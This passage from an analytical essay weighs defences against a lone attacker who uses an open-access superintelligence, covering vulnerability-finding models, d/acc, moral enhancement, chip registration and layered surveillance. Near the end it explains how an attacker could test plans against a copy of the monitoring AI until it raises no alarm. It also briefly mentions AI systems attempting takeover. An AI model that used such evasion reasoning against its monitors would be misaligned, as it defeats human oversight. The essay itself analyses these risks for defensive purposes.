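zero days. With ten flaws and equal effort, he expects 0.9 zero days when each side spends one unit, 2.5 when each spends five, and none when each spends ten.

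According to the formula, a lone attacker has a substantial chance of finding a usable flaw even against a much richer society, unless the defenders find nearly all the flaws. If a system has 10,000 flaws and the attacker can find only one, defenders who make 100 times his effort find 100 flaws, and there is a 99 per cent chance that his is not among them. At 5,000 times his effort, he still has a 50 per cent chance of a usable flaw. At 10,000 times, the defenders find every flaw and he has no chance.

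This is a good reason for defenders to have a superintelligence, since ordinary programmers have little hope of finding nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that better tools would decisively favour defence if they could find large majorities of the flaws faster than developers introduced new ones. They consider the short-term effect ambiguous, because more searching may help attackers at first, but automated tools may also tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. Under open access both sides would be running the same system, so defenders who searched first could find much of what the attacker would. They could also afford the search, since a company can attack its own network for the same couple of hundred dollars that one of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost in the British government's test.

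Missile defence follows a different pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a model in which the attacker fires A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors and divides them evenly, each interceptor hits its missile with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the target with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If P is one half, Q is one and there are three interceptors for every missile, one missile in eight gets through on average. Eight missiles then produce one hit and 800 produce 100, even though the defence grew as fast as the attack. Twenty interceptors per missile would let only about one in a million through, but defenders who did not know the target would need that many at every possible target.

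The two cases differ in whether defenders can eventually cover every route of attack. They can in principle find every flaw in a program, but they probably cannot surround a ship with a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Still, defensive drones could hover, coordinate and each destroy several attackers, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that very large swarms would end up favouring the defender.

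They leave attacks with pathogens to later research, though disease may matter more than any case they model. Full coverage against such an attack would mean protecting nearly everyone from a germ that nobody has seen before.

### The case for spreading the defence

Altman relied on good people outnumbering bad ones. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts more weight on what those people build. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants protective technologies to develop faster than harmful ones, without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and expects hard defence to lead to a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. In the contest model, he wants to lower t.

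Buterin reports progress on open-source vaccines, privacy tools and public recognition that clean indoor air matters. His examples, mostly from 2024, are evidence that people are working on such defenses, but they don't show that the defenses would stop a determined killer.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that if advanced AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there may be too little time to build the defences. He offers two responses. The first is legal liability for harm done with AI, preferably falling on users. This would not deter someone who expects to die, and Buterin concedes that some users could never pay for a catastrophe. His better idea for this case is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Every data centre and laboratory would then have a financial reason to improve its security.

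If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that stops it unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. But he would exempt consumer hardware, so an attacker who already had a copy that ran on it could keep using that copy during the pause.

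Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, also distrust central solutions. They discuss an "active shield" against weapons based on advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). The shield would be a network of devices that detect an attack and respond at once. The devices would also watch one another and act against any that malfunctioned. Engineers could simulate the shield before anyone could build it or the weapons, which would give them time to publish the design and let several countries agree to switch it on together.

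Many parties would build and check the shield, but the finished system would hold what Peterson and colleagues call "an effective monopoly of force", which makes the proposal less decentralised than it seems. They also concede that preventing biological attacks, as opposed to resisting them, would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state.

The technologist Ramez Naam defends the most permissive version. In *Plural AI*, an interview from 2 November, Naam (2026) argues for spreading AI capabilities widely because he considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He compares AI to the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone rather than to nuclear weapons, and notes that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI declared full control over printing presses necessary. He thinks broad access lets defenders everywhere secure their own systems and lets people use one company's AI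 to check another's.

In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam argues that those who think AI is too dangerous for a plural world must provide extremely strong evidence, not hypotheticals. He expects accidents and malicious use, as with every earlier technology, but points out that nearly all of them improved lives overall. That record is weak reassurance about a rare catastrophe, however, because a hundred beneficial inventions would not make up for one that let any user kill a billion people.

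Naam told the interviewers he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That condition is a poor fit for a malicious user, because a person and a model would be acting together, and they could kill more than a billion people without coming near extinction. Convincing evidence might also arrive only with the attack itself, for the reasons Nielsen gives in his persuasion paradoxes.

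Naam's argument supports having many AI providers more strongly than it supports open access. He says that competition between several companies with closed models is already far less risky than a single laboratory and makes monopoly less likely, and that open weights add to this. Competing hosted services, each with safeguards, would therefore keep much of what he values while giving a lone attacker less help than unrestricted copies would.

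### Software, disease and physical attack

Distributed defence works best when one person's solution can protect everyone. This is roughly true of software, because a fix can be copied with almost no effort. Naam thinks defence has the structural advantage in software in the long run, but he expects break-ins to get worse first, because attackers adapt quickly and defenders take time to deploy the defences they have.

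That delay can last for decades. Peterson and colleagues say that researchers had worked out most of the techniques for largely secure computer systems by the 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can do only what it has been specifically authorized to do, so breaking into one program does not give an attacker access to the whole machine. The techniques never spread widely because a multi-trillion-dollar industry had already built on less secure systems. Peterson and colleagues expect that even a massive breach would lead to more spending on familiar methods that cannot work, because those methods count as best practice. They would prefer to grow secure systems inside the existing ones until they can replace them. They compare this to building codes that require owners to reinforce against earthquakes when they renovate.

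A superintelligence could speed this up greatly, since rewriting software is intellectual work. It would help less with equipment that cannot be updated or that must keep running. If 99 per cent of a million vulnerable machines receive a fix, 10,000 remain vulnerable, and attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw.

The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 in 2026 gave approved users a head start, but those users may have only a few months to find flaws and get the fixes installed before open models catch up. AISI's tests cannot show whether that is long enough, because nobody was defending the simulated networks.

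Disease is harder to defend against because vaccine doses, unlike a vaccine's design, can't be sent across the world in a second. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* grants that infrastructure defences might keep up with attackers but describes human bodies as "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". In a speculative comparison, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates biology as strongly favouring offence at present.

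Buterin gives the best reason for hope. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could have been five times worse than Covid. Pocket devices can test the air for the new virus within a day after it is identified, and most buildings already filter their air. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak disappears within two months.

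This story is fictional, but its principle is sound. An outbreak shrinks once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Suppose each carrier would normally infect four people. If filters halve that to two, and changes in public behaviour then cut transmission by 60 per cent, each carrier infects 0.8. Defenders can therefore end an outbreak even if they miss many infections, which is much easier than having to block every attack. Filters also work against airborne germs that nobody has identified yet. But people would have to install them in billions of rooms beforehand, and an attacker could look for a germ that they do not stop.

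Physical attacks mostly damage the place they hit, which limits what one person can do with explosives or a few drones. The exceptions are attacks on systems that very large numbers of people depend on. Peterson and colleagues point to the American electricity grid, where a computer attack could also destroy equipment and leave several states without power for months. They cite an estimate from Lloyd's, the insurance market, of up to $1 trillion in damage. Repairs would take far longer than the attack because they depend on heavy industry. Better software could prevent the attack, since it begins in a computer, and Peterson and colleagues call upgrading the grid's software by far the most urgent of their recommendations.

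### What defenders are allowed to do

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* raises a difficulty for all of these plans. The post is mostly about AI systems that try to take over, but it also covers systems that do so on their owner's orders. A defensive AI answers to people or organisations that must obey the law, while an attacker's AI can spread across hacked servers, pay helpers with stolen money and manipulate anyone. AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that good AI will take down bad AI, and the post asks whether the law would allow it to.

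Whether defenders could stop the attacker depends on who runs the defence. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but can legally do little on anyone else's. Police have wider powers, but only inside their own country and only once somebody has broken the law. An army can act abroad at the risk of starting a war, and usually cannot act against its own country's citizens. Secret services have more freedom, but their operations abroad could also lead to escalation if discovered. An AI that advises a head of government or takes over the functions of a state could do whatever the constitution permits, so it would have to be extremely trustworthy.

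The post may overstate how hard it is to stop a lone killer. Preparing a mass murder is already a crime almost everywhere, so police who know about the plot don't have to wait for the attack. Defenders also have advantages a fugitive lacks, such as lawful income, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Their main disadvantage is that they don't know who is planning what. They could find out by searching everyone's computers and laboratories, but the law in free countries forbids that. A legislature could change the law, although the post warns that looser rules for defensive AI might also threaten citizens.

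The law matters less for protective measures that don't target particular people, such as filtering the air in a school or repairing a flaw in one's own software, because they don't require a warrant. They also fit Buterin's principle of not assuming that the good side is in charge. But they have to cover every serious route to catastrophe. The post's "single domain theorem", which is true almost by definition, is that if offence wins in one domain, and that domain is enough for a takeover, success in all the others makes no difference.

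The same logic applies to mass killing. If one route of attack has three independent layers of defence that each stop 90 per cent of attempts, one attempt in a thousand gets through. If another route has only one such layer, one in ten gets through, and the attacker could use a superintelligence to find that route.

### Waiting for a small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Alexander says he is now neutral about open-weight models. He originally objected because he assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak and let anyone become a leading developer. Instead, people who download a model can use it but lack the computing power to build a better one. He also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their owners time to warn everyone and prepare.

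Misuse by humans troubles him more, but he thinks society will react in time. Governments hate paying to prepare for disasters, but they act quickly, or overreact, after one. If criminals use open models to do billions of dollars in damage, he expects governments to ban them long before the internet collapses. He reasons the same way about biological terrorism. Most people who attempt it are bad at it, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first successes should be small but frighten governments into acting.

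Alexander acknowledges that the argument fails if nobody attempts an attack while AI provides only a little help. Suppose serious attempts come at random, once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling their effect to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance that the year passes without any attempt, and so without a warning, is about 61 per cent. He expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. At four attempts a year, the chance falls below two per cent, though a failed attempt might go unnoticed or not frighten anyone enough to act.

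A ban also has to come before the weights of a superintelligence are public. If a modest model helps somebody kill two people, governments can still stop the publication of the next, more dangerous one. A ban imposed after a superintelligence is published would take it away from defenders who obey the law and leave it with anyone who kept a copy illegally.

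## Whether a society of enhanced people would be safer

Bans, vaccines and secure software all leave people's motives unchanged. A society whose members can redesign themselves might also change those motives, or notice a murderous one before anyone acts on it. How much this would help depends on the kind of transhuman collective they form.

### Three kinds of collective

In the loosest kind, each person gains new abilities but keeps a separate mind. *Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024) describes a swarm of AI agents that surrounds a researcher and supplies ideas and quick assessments. Ideally these feel like the researcher's own intuitions, but the researcher still makes the decisions through deliberation. A society of such people would detect threats better, because millions of observers with expert help could notice a strange purchase or an unfamiliar illness. But they would still have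 to persuade one another before acting together, and they could respond only as fast as people approved each step. The angry member would also gain the same abilities and keep a private will.

People could form a closer kind of collective by joining their minds. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) discusses artificial links between brains that work like the connection between the two halves of one brain. If people could also copy and share memories, most might stop being distinct individuals in any real sense. Others in the collective could then feel hatred forming in one member long before it became a plan. They could also act quickly because they would not need to explain what they all already knew.

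Enhanced people might still be slow to agree. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), a workshop report, notes that people facing a threat may not agree that it exists, as global warming shows, and that some people lose more than others by acting against it. Shared memories would help people agree on the facts, but perhaps would not solve the problem of unequal losses.

The safety of a joined mind depends heavily on how it makes decisions. Suppose a billion people form a million groups of 1,000, and each person has an independent one in a million chance of wanting to commit mass murder. If any member can use the group's powers alone, about 1,000 groups are dangerous. If two members must consent, the expected number falls to 0.5. But independence is a poor assumption for people who share feelings, because one member's hatred could spread to the rest. The consent rule also covers only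 the group's own powers, so under open access a member could leave and ask a superintelligence for help alone.

In the remaining kind, people keep separate minds and delegate their defence to a shared superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a proposal for a network of AI systems that would monitor the world and police other AIs. Such a network could watch continuously, follow a single plan and respond at machine speed. But its users would give up the protection of many independent defenders, so one serious error could leave everyone exposed.

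### The case for moral enhancement

Unlike these arrangements, moral enhancement is meant to make people kinder, through drugs, genetic changes or other biological means. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu advocate it. Their paper *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) starts from the claim that it is much easier to harm people than to help them to the same extent. Most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any day, but few will ever have the chance to save as many people, because lives must already be in danger and the rescuer must be in a position to save them.

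They add that a life depends on countless conditions, and that removing any one of them can end it. A killer therefore takes away all the good in the victim's future, while a rescuer secures only one of the many things that future requires. The extreme case is what they call Ultimate Harm, which makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can do as much good as that would do harm, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

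Persson and Savulescu also argued that scientific progress gives more people the means to kill millions, and that cognitive enhancement, which makes people better at thinking, would speed up that progress. They reasoned that a large population is bound to include a few people who would use those means, so the danger keeps growing unless nearly everyone becomes more moral. They expected that perhaps millions of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century, and they listed artificial intelligence among the possible means.

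They believe biology can help because altruism and the sense of justice, which they consider the core moral dispositions, seem to be partly inherited. Their evidence includes similarities between identical twins and a claimed average difference in empathy between women and men. This evidence is some reason to think a treatment is possible, but it does not identify one. They concede that such treatments are not imminent and may come too late.

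Open access to a superintelligence changes this argument, because an attacker who can use the machine's intelligence does not need an enhanced brain. Holding back cognitive enhancement would therefore do little to keep him from the means of mass murder, and changing his motives would become more valuable.

### Harris's reply

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the philosopher John Harris (2010) rejects the claim that harming people is easier than saving them. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in minutes, and that hardly anyone can save 32 lives so quickly. Harris responds with the example of Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people. He also cites vaccines, which have saved enormous numbers of lives, and says that a good person could save the world as fast as a bad person could destroy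 it, by killing the bad person first.

Persson and Savulescu answer that chances like Schuringa's are rare, and that stopping one attacker today does not stop another tomorrow. They add that the campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, and that spreading a disease takes less medical knowledge than preventing it. Their argument is sound for a lone attacker, who can choose the time and place. Harris has a better case about institutions, because a permanent protection such as a vaccine keeps saving lives long after its inventors have finished.

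Harris also fears that if cognitive enhancement is delayed, people will die of diseases that better minds could have cured. He considers such enhancement the best available defence against engineered germs, asteroids and incompetence. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never proposed a halt and want research on both cognitive and moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add a practical reason not to halt: slower cognitive progress would also delay moral enhancement.

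Harris's deeper objection is that there is no virtue in doing what one must. He quotes Milton's God, who made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He also doubts that any treatment could weaken only bad emotions. A strong aversion to people who torture, for instance, seems to be part of a sound morality.

Persson and Savulescu argue that enhancement would leave people free on either of two views of freedom. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine their choices, enhancement only makes them choose what they believe is right more often, as the most virtuous people already do. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment can fully determine them either. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, also deny that stronger sympathy would bypass reasoning, because they mean a greater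 capacity to feel sympathy when there is a reason for it. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* argues that people who are able to be moral may still need help, since they often give in to temptation.

The dilemma is a reasonable defence of freedom, but if free people can always resist the treatment, the treatment cannot guarantee that none of them will attack. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow questions whether such treatments count as moral enhancement at all. If changing someone's feelings with a drug makes that person more moral, he argues, then alcohol and ecstasy can do it too.

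### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu imagine a computer, the God Machine, that would provide the missing guarantee. It monitors everyone's mental states, and when someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds without their noticing. It does not prevent lesser wrongs such as petty theft. An elected assembly could review borderline cases, but the machine would stop the members from legalising the killing of innocent people.

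This is a thought experiment about a common superintelligence with the greatest possible powers of detection and response. Persson and Savulescu do not call it moral enhancement, because it blocks bad decisions without improving anybody's motives, and they doubt it will ever exist. They argue that people who would have behaved well anyway still act freely, since the machine never has to intervene in their decisions. They compare the lost freedom to the limits that laws already impose, but admit that, unlike a law, the machine's prohibition cannot be broken.

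In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replies that people can lose a freedom without noticing. Someone whose government has secretly cancelled their passport is worse off, even if they never try to travel. He also points out that a machine able to make such judgements would have to think for itself. It might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people astray, and arrange for all future children to be born without them.

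The passport example is a weak objection to a ban on mass murder, because the freedom to kill a billion people is worth almost nothing compared with their lives. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, likewise thinks critics still have to explain why the freedom to fall should outweigh the value of people behaving morally. Harris's worry about the machine's judgement is much more serious. Anyone who captured a machine that can rewrite every decision would control everyone it monitors, and a mistake in its rules could do as much damage as the attackers it was built to stop.

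Harris also thinks his opponents have quietly retreated. In 2008 they wanted an enhancement strong enough to ensure that no catastrophe would happen, but by 2016 they wrote mostly about improving motivation. How much moral enhancement would help against a lone attacker depends on whether it can guarantee safety or only improve people's motivation.

### Why halving the number of attackers does so little

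Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would protect much against weapons that anyone can use. If one attacker is enough, reducing the apocalyptic residual from thousands of people to one achieves nothing. Even if more attackers are needed, halving the residual removes only 5 to 10 per cent of the risk.

A formula shows when that estimate holds. Let R be the number of people in the residual and n the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation. Suppose that n could lie anywhere within a range of W powers of ten, starting at 10ᵃ, and that each power of ten is equally likely. Devastation follows if n is no greater than R, so as long as R lies within the range, the risk is

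(log₁₀ R − a) / W

Halving R lowers its logarithm by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, so the risk falls by 0.301/W. That is 5.0 percentage points if the range covers six powers of ten (W = 6) and 10.0 if it covers three (W = 3). Dividing R by any other number k lowers the risk by (log₁₀ k)/W.

| Residual divided by | Fall in risk, six powers of ten | Fall in risk, three powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 10 points |
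| 10 | 17 points | 33 points |
| 100 | 33 points | 67 points |

These points equal percentages of the whole risk only if R starts at the top of the range, where devastation is certain. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, a fall of five points removes a tenth of it. If R is so large that even half of it exceeds the top of the range, halving R has no effect.

Bostrom's other figures suggest that the last case is a real possibility. He gives five equally likely cases for how many people one attacker can kill, rising in roughly tenfold steps from a million to everyone. Even in the mildest case, 1,200 attackers would be enough to reach his threshold for devastation, and he finds 8,000 plausible. The table assumes that all the attackers succeed and that each kills different people.

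| People in the residual | Cases in which they could devastate civilisation |
|---|---|
| 1,200 or more | 5 of 5 |
| 120 to 1,199 | 4 of 5 |
| 12 to 119 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 to 11 | 2 of 5 |
| 1 | 1 of 5 |
| 0 | None |

Halving the number of these people from 8,000 to 4,000 would not lower the risk, because 4,000 is still enough in every case. The risk would start to fall only once society had won 85 per cent of them over.

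Moral enhancement might reduce the number of people who would attack by far more than half. Suppose that malice follows a normal curve and that only the most malicious one in a million people would attack. If a treatment reduced everyone's malice by half a standard deviation, only about one person in 13 million would still be malicious enough to attack. The number of would-be attackers would fall from 8,000 to about 600, because a small shift in the average has a large effect at the extremes. Those 600 could still devastate civilisation in four of the five cases. The treatment may also work less well on would-be attackers than on other people, since someone who kills because of a delusion does not necessarily lack sympathy.

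Bostrom allows one exception to his pessimism: radically re-engineering human nature across the whole world. A transhuman collective might be able to attempt this.

### Whether a collective could reach zero

To be safer, a society of enhanced people would first have to include everybody. If 99.9 per cent of eight billion people accepted enhancement, eight million would not, and if one person in a million is a potential attacker, those eight million would include about eight. The number could well be higher, because someone who wants to kill has a reason to refuse a treatment that would remove the wish. Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Harris objects that even a universal treatment would only reduce malevolence, and by Persson and Savulescu's own account a few malevolent people are enough to make the risk unacceptable.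 An enhanced society that governed only part of the world would also have to worry about everyone outside it.

Enhanced people might not keep the values they started with. Sotala and Yampolskiy review several ways this could happen among uploads, human minds transferred to computers. Some uploads might install modules that make them more productive but alter their values, and could then outcompete uploads that refused. Employers would want to copy the most useful workers, so willingness to be copied and deleted would spread. Some copies might come to see their own deletion as unimportant as long as other copies survived.

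That last change would weaken an old protection against mass murder. An attacker today usually has to risk dying or spending life in prison, and few people accept that risk for any cause. A copy that did not count deletion as death would lose little by carrying out a suicide attack. It would still want its other copies to survive, so it would have a reason to avoid killing everyone, but not to avoid killing a billion strangers.

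New minds would also have to be safe from the start. If a society created 100 billion of them and its moral safeguards failed for one in a billion, it would produce about 100 dangerous minds. Copying makes the total less predictable. A million copies of one carefully examined mind might all be harmless, and examining one mind is much easier than examining a million. But if the examiners missed a hidden hatred, the society would have a million attackers who shared the same aim and trusted one another from the beginning.

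Even a collective with no malicious members could acquire one through a break-in. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how an attacker who seized the computer running an upload could immediately replace the upload with a mind loyal to the attacker. With enough stolen personal information, the replacement might pass as the original. Inside a joined mind, it would have access to the other members' thoughts and trust. The rule that two members must consent would offer much less protection, because the attacker would only need to replace two members.

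Even if the number of attackers fell to zero, it might therefore not stay there. The collective would have to keep checking new members, old members and the equipment that runs them, and Harris is probably right that nobody can ever ensure safety. An enhancement that brought the number of attackers close to zero would still be valuable when a catastrophe needs many attackers, and it would leave the police with fewer people to find.

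### New protections and new weaknesses

Enhancement technology could itself become a weapon. Nielsen warns that brain-computer interfaces, other neurotechnology and increased intelligence may help against a superintelligence that escapes control, but may also create new kinds of misuse and so backfire. For example, a criminal might implant a murderous impulse through the same kind of interface that a doctor uses to correct one. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that better problem-solving also makes dangerous technologies easier to develop.

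Enhancement could also weaken people's reluctance to harm others. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* gives hypothetical examples of soldiers who take something to forget their atrocities, so they can commit them repeatedly without trauma, and a businessman who suppresses his altruism to become more efficient. Enhanced people might also become so different from unenhanced people that they no longer sympathise with them. A collective that enhanced only some people could end up with more potential attackers than before, including some of its most capable members.

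Uploads could not catch a disease, which would remove one of the most dangerous ways to attack ordinary people, but they would depend entirely on computers, where an attack can spread within minutes. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that one flaw in widely used software could affect a very large number of uploads, and that a problem that only inconveniences people today could kill them. Backups on disconnected machines would allow many of the victims to return, unless the attacker had corrupted the backups earlier.

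A society of enhanced people would be more likely to survive an attack it failed to prevent if their minds had different designs. Suppose that each design has a one per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw that an attacker could exploit. If everyone uses the same design, there is a one per cent chance that everyone dies. If the population is divided equally among 100 designs with independent flaws, the expected share of deaths is still one per cent, but the chance of losing even a tenth of the population is less than one in ten million. The chance of reaching Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent is even lower. Joining minds together or relying on a common superintelligence would tend to reduce this variety, because both work best when everyone uses compatible systems.

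## Monitoring and interception across the whole world

Even if a society had redesigned its members, one of them might still use an unrestricted superintelligence to prepare a mass murder. If regulators cannot close off access, they have to find and stop such preparations anywhere in the world. Bostrom calls this preventive policing, in which a state monitors people closely enough to intercept a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. Most police work today starts after a crime and relies on the fear of punishment to prevent further crimes.

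### Why punishment is not enough

In a simple model of deterrence, a rational person refrains from a crime if the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, q, is greater than what the crime is worth to them. Governments can therefore deter most crimes by catching more criminals or punishing them more severely. But someone who intends to die in the attack has already given up nearly everything the state could take, so F is close to zero, and so is qF, even if q is 100 per cent. For this reason, Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate against the apocalyptic residual.

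Interception works because it removes G. A man who would gladly die in a massacre gains nothing if he is arrested a week before it. A high chance of interception might deter some attackers, though someone with nothing to lose may still try.

Penalties can still deter the people an attacker relies on. Laboratory owners, chip dealers and hosting companies have businesses to protect, so laws that make them check their customers can work even against an attacker who ignores the law himself. Penalties can also deter an extortionist, who has to stay alive and free to spend the money.

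Bostrom also considers less drastic remedies and finds that none of them works in every case. Censorship and controls on materials can fail, as they do in his "easy nukes" story, and one inventor being more careful makes almost no difference if others are careless.

### Registering computers and guarding suppliers

Regulators can start by monitoring equipment, before they monitor people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Trusted companies could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the records. Officials would use tamper-evident cameras to monitor the chips between visits and satellites to look for undeclared sites. They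 would also check that chips declared broken were really out of use.

Features built into the chips could help with monitoring. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal makes the round trip between a server at a known location and a chip within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 300 kilometres from that server. Repeating the test from several servers narrows the chip's position further. A chip could also shut down unless it regularly received a cryptographic permit, or block connections to chips that are not on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

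Like other limits on computing power, registration would do little to stop a person who already had the weights and needed only a single copy, which eight accelerators can run. A law that required registration above 1,000 accelerators would not cover him. A limit low enough to cover him would also cover many small companies and university departments, whose use of the chips would look much like his. A rental company could inspect what its customers run, but nobody inspects what runs on a machine in a private house.

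Monitoring could also cover suppliers of physical goods. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies that make DNA to order already screen customers to block the creation of dangerous germs. Bostrom suggests going further and allowing only a few closely monitored companies to buy DNA synthesis machines, which they would use to provide synthesis as a service. He also recommends background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, and stricter know-your-customer rules throughout the biotechnology trade.

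These chokepoints depend on suppliers sharing what they know. Suppose 50 companies each have an independent 99 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous order. An attacker who can try them all has about a 39 per cent chance of finding one that accepts. If every refusal is reported to the police and leads to his arrest before he can try another company, his chance falls to one per cent. Even so, a superintelligence would look for a plan that needs no unusual supplies, and an attack carried out entirely on computers involves no supplier.

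### The High-tech Panopticon

If an attacker can avoid every chokepoint, the remaining option is to monitor people. Bostrom describes what a very intense version might look like and calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after the prison design in which a guard can see every inmate. He gives parts of it names that sound like propaganda, and he offers it as an illustration without saying whether anyone should build it.

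1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras pointing in several directions and microphones.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI programs interpret them in real time and classify what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects.
3. If the programs detect something suspicious, they send the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens.
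4. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or request a better view.
5. If that does not settle the matter, the officer can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest or another penalty.

People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, such as most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and programs monitor the officers. Encryption gives the wearer little protection, because the cameras record what he types and what appears on his screen.

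This last feature matters a great deal for a user of a superintelligence, because monitors could see him asking for help, perhaps weeks before he bought anything. An amateur who depends on the machine at every step would give them another chance to catch him each time he consulted it.

That advantage could disappear in a transhuman collective. A person who communicates with an AI through an implant has no screen for a camera to film and might not move their hands. The authorities would then have to monitor the implant, or monitor thoughts as Persson and Savulescu's God Machine does. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, so their monitors would have to work inside the computers that run them.

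How well surveillance works depends, in Bostrom's account, on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. A short calculation shows why the length is so important. Suppose the authorities look at each person at random moments and always recognise a plot when they see one. If they make λ checks a day on average and the visible preparations last T days, they miss the plot with probability

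e^(−λT)

If the authorities check once every ten days, they miss about 5 per cent of plots that take 30 days and about 90 per cent of plots that take one day. To miss only 5 per cent of the one-day plots, they would need to check three times a day. If a superintelligence shortens the work, the authorities would therefore need to move from occasional inspection towards continuous watching.

Bostrom thinks existing technology, if fully used, could protect against a considerable part of Type-1 vulnerabilities. That is plausible for a bomb that takes weeks to build in a shed, but much less so for a criminal experiment that looks exactly like a laboratory worker's ordinary job. A superintelligent monitor would probably detect more than today's programs, but if two activities involve the same movements and materials, only the person's intention distinguishes them.

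### How reliable the layers have to be

Suppose regulators control computing, check suppliers and monitor people, and each of these three layers stops 95 per cent of attackers, an excellent record for most kinds of policing. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attacker gets past all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

Bostrom's plausible figure for the apocalyptic residual is also about 8,000 people. If all of them try, an average of one will succeed, and the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent.

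| Independent layers, each missing 5% | Expected successes among 8,000 attackers | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | practically 100% |
| 2 | 20 | practically 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 0.25% |

To bring the chance of any attack succeeding below one per cent, the layers together must miss no more than about one attacker in 800,000. If there were three equally effective layers, each could miss no more than about 1.1 per cent. New attackers will also keep appearing as people grow up or become bitter. If every decade brings 8,000 new attempts and a one per cent risk, the risk over a century is nearly 10 per cent.

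The calculation is pessimistic in one way, because many people willing to cause a catastrophe would never try. If only 80 of the 8,000 tried, three layers would leave about a one per cent chance that any of them succeeded.

The assumption of independence is more worrying, and it errs in the other direction. Hendrycks and colleagues compare their safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a stack lets little through because the holes rarely line up. This works well against accidents and against attackers who try things more or less at random, but an attacker with a superintelligence can search for the place where the holes do line up.

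The attacker could have the system design a plan that avoids whatever the monitoring layers have in common, such as a single database of suspicious purchases. If the monitors run the same publicly available AI that he does, he can test the plan on a copy at home and revise it until the copy raises no alarm. If the layers share computers, a single break-in might disable several of them at once.

Let c be the chance that the attacker has a plan that defeats every layer at once. With three layers that otherwise each miss 5 per cent, his chance of success is

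c + (1 − c) × 0.05³

If c is only one in a thousand for each attacker separately, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to nine. Extra layers with the same weakness barely help, because they can't bring an attacker's chance of success below c, however many there are. A plan that works for one attacker may also work for all 8,000, so one oversight could let thousands of attacks succeed.

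Defenders can make the layers less alike by keeping some sensors secret, timing inspections at random, using different AI systems for different layers, and leaving some decisions to people whom the attacker cannot copy. They can also use their own superintelligence to look for plans that would get through, and close the gaps first. They can practise openly, while the attacker has to ask his questions while being monitored. These measures would not make the layers fully independent, but they could make c much smaller.

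### Why every state would have to take part

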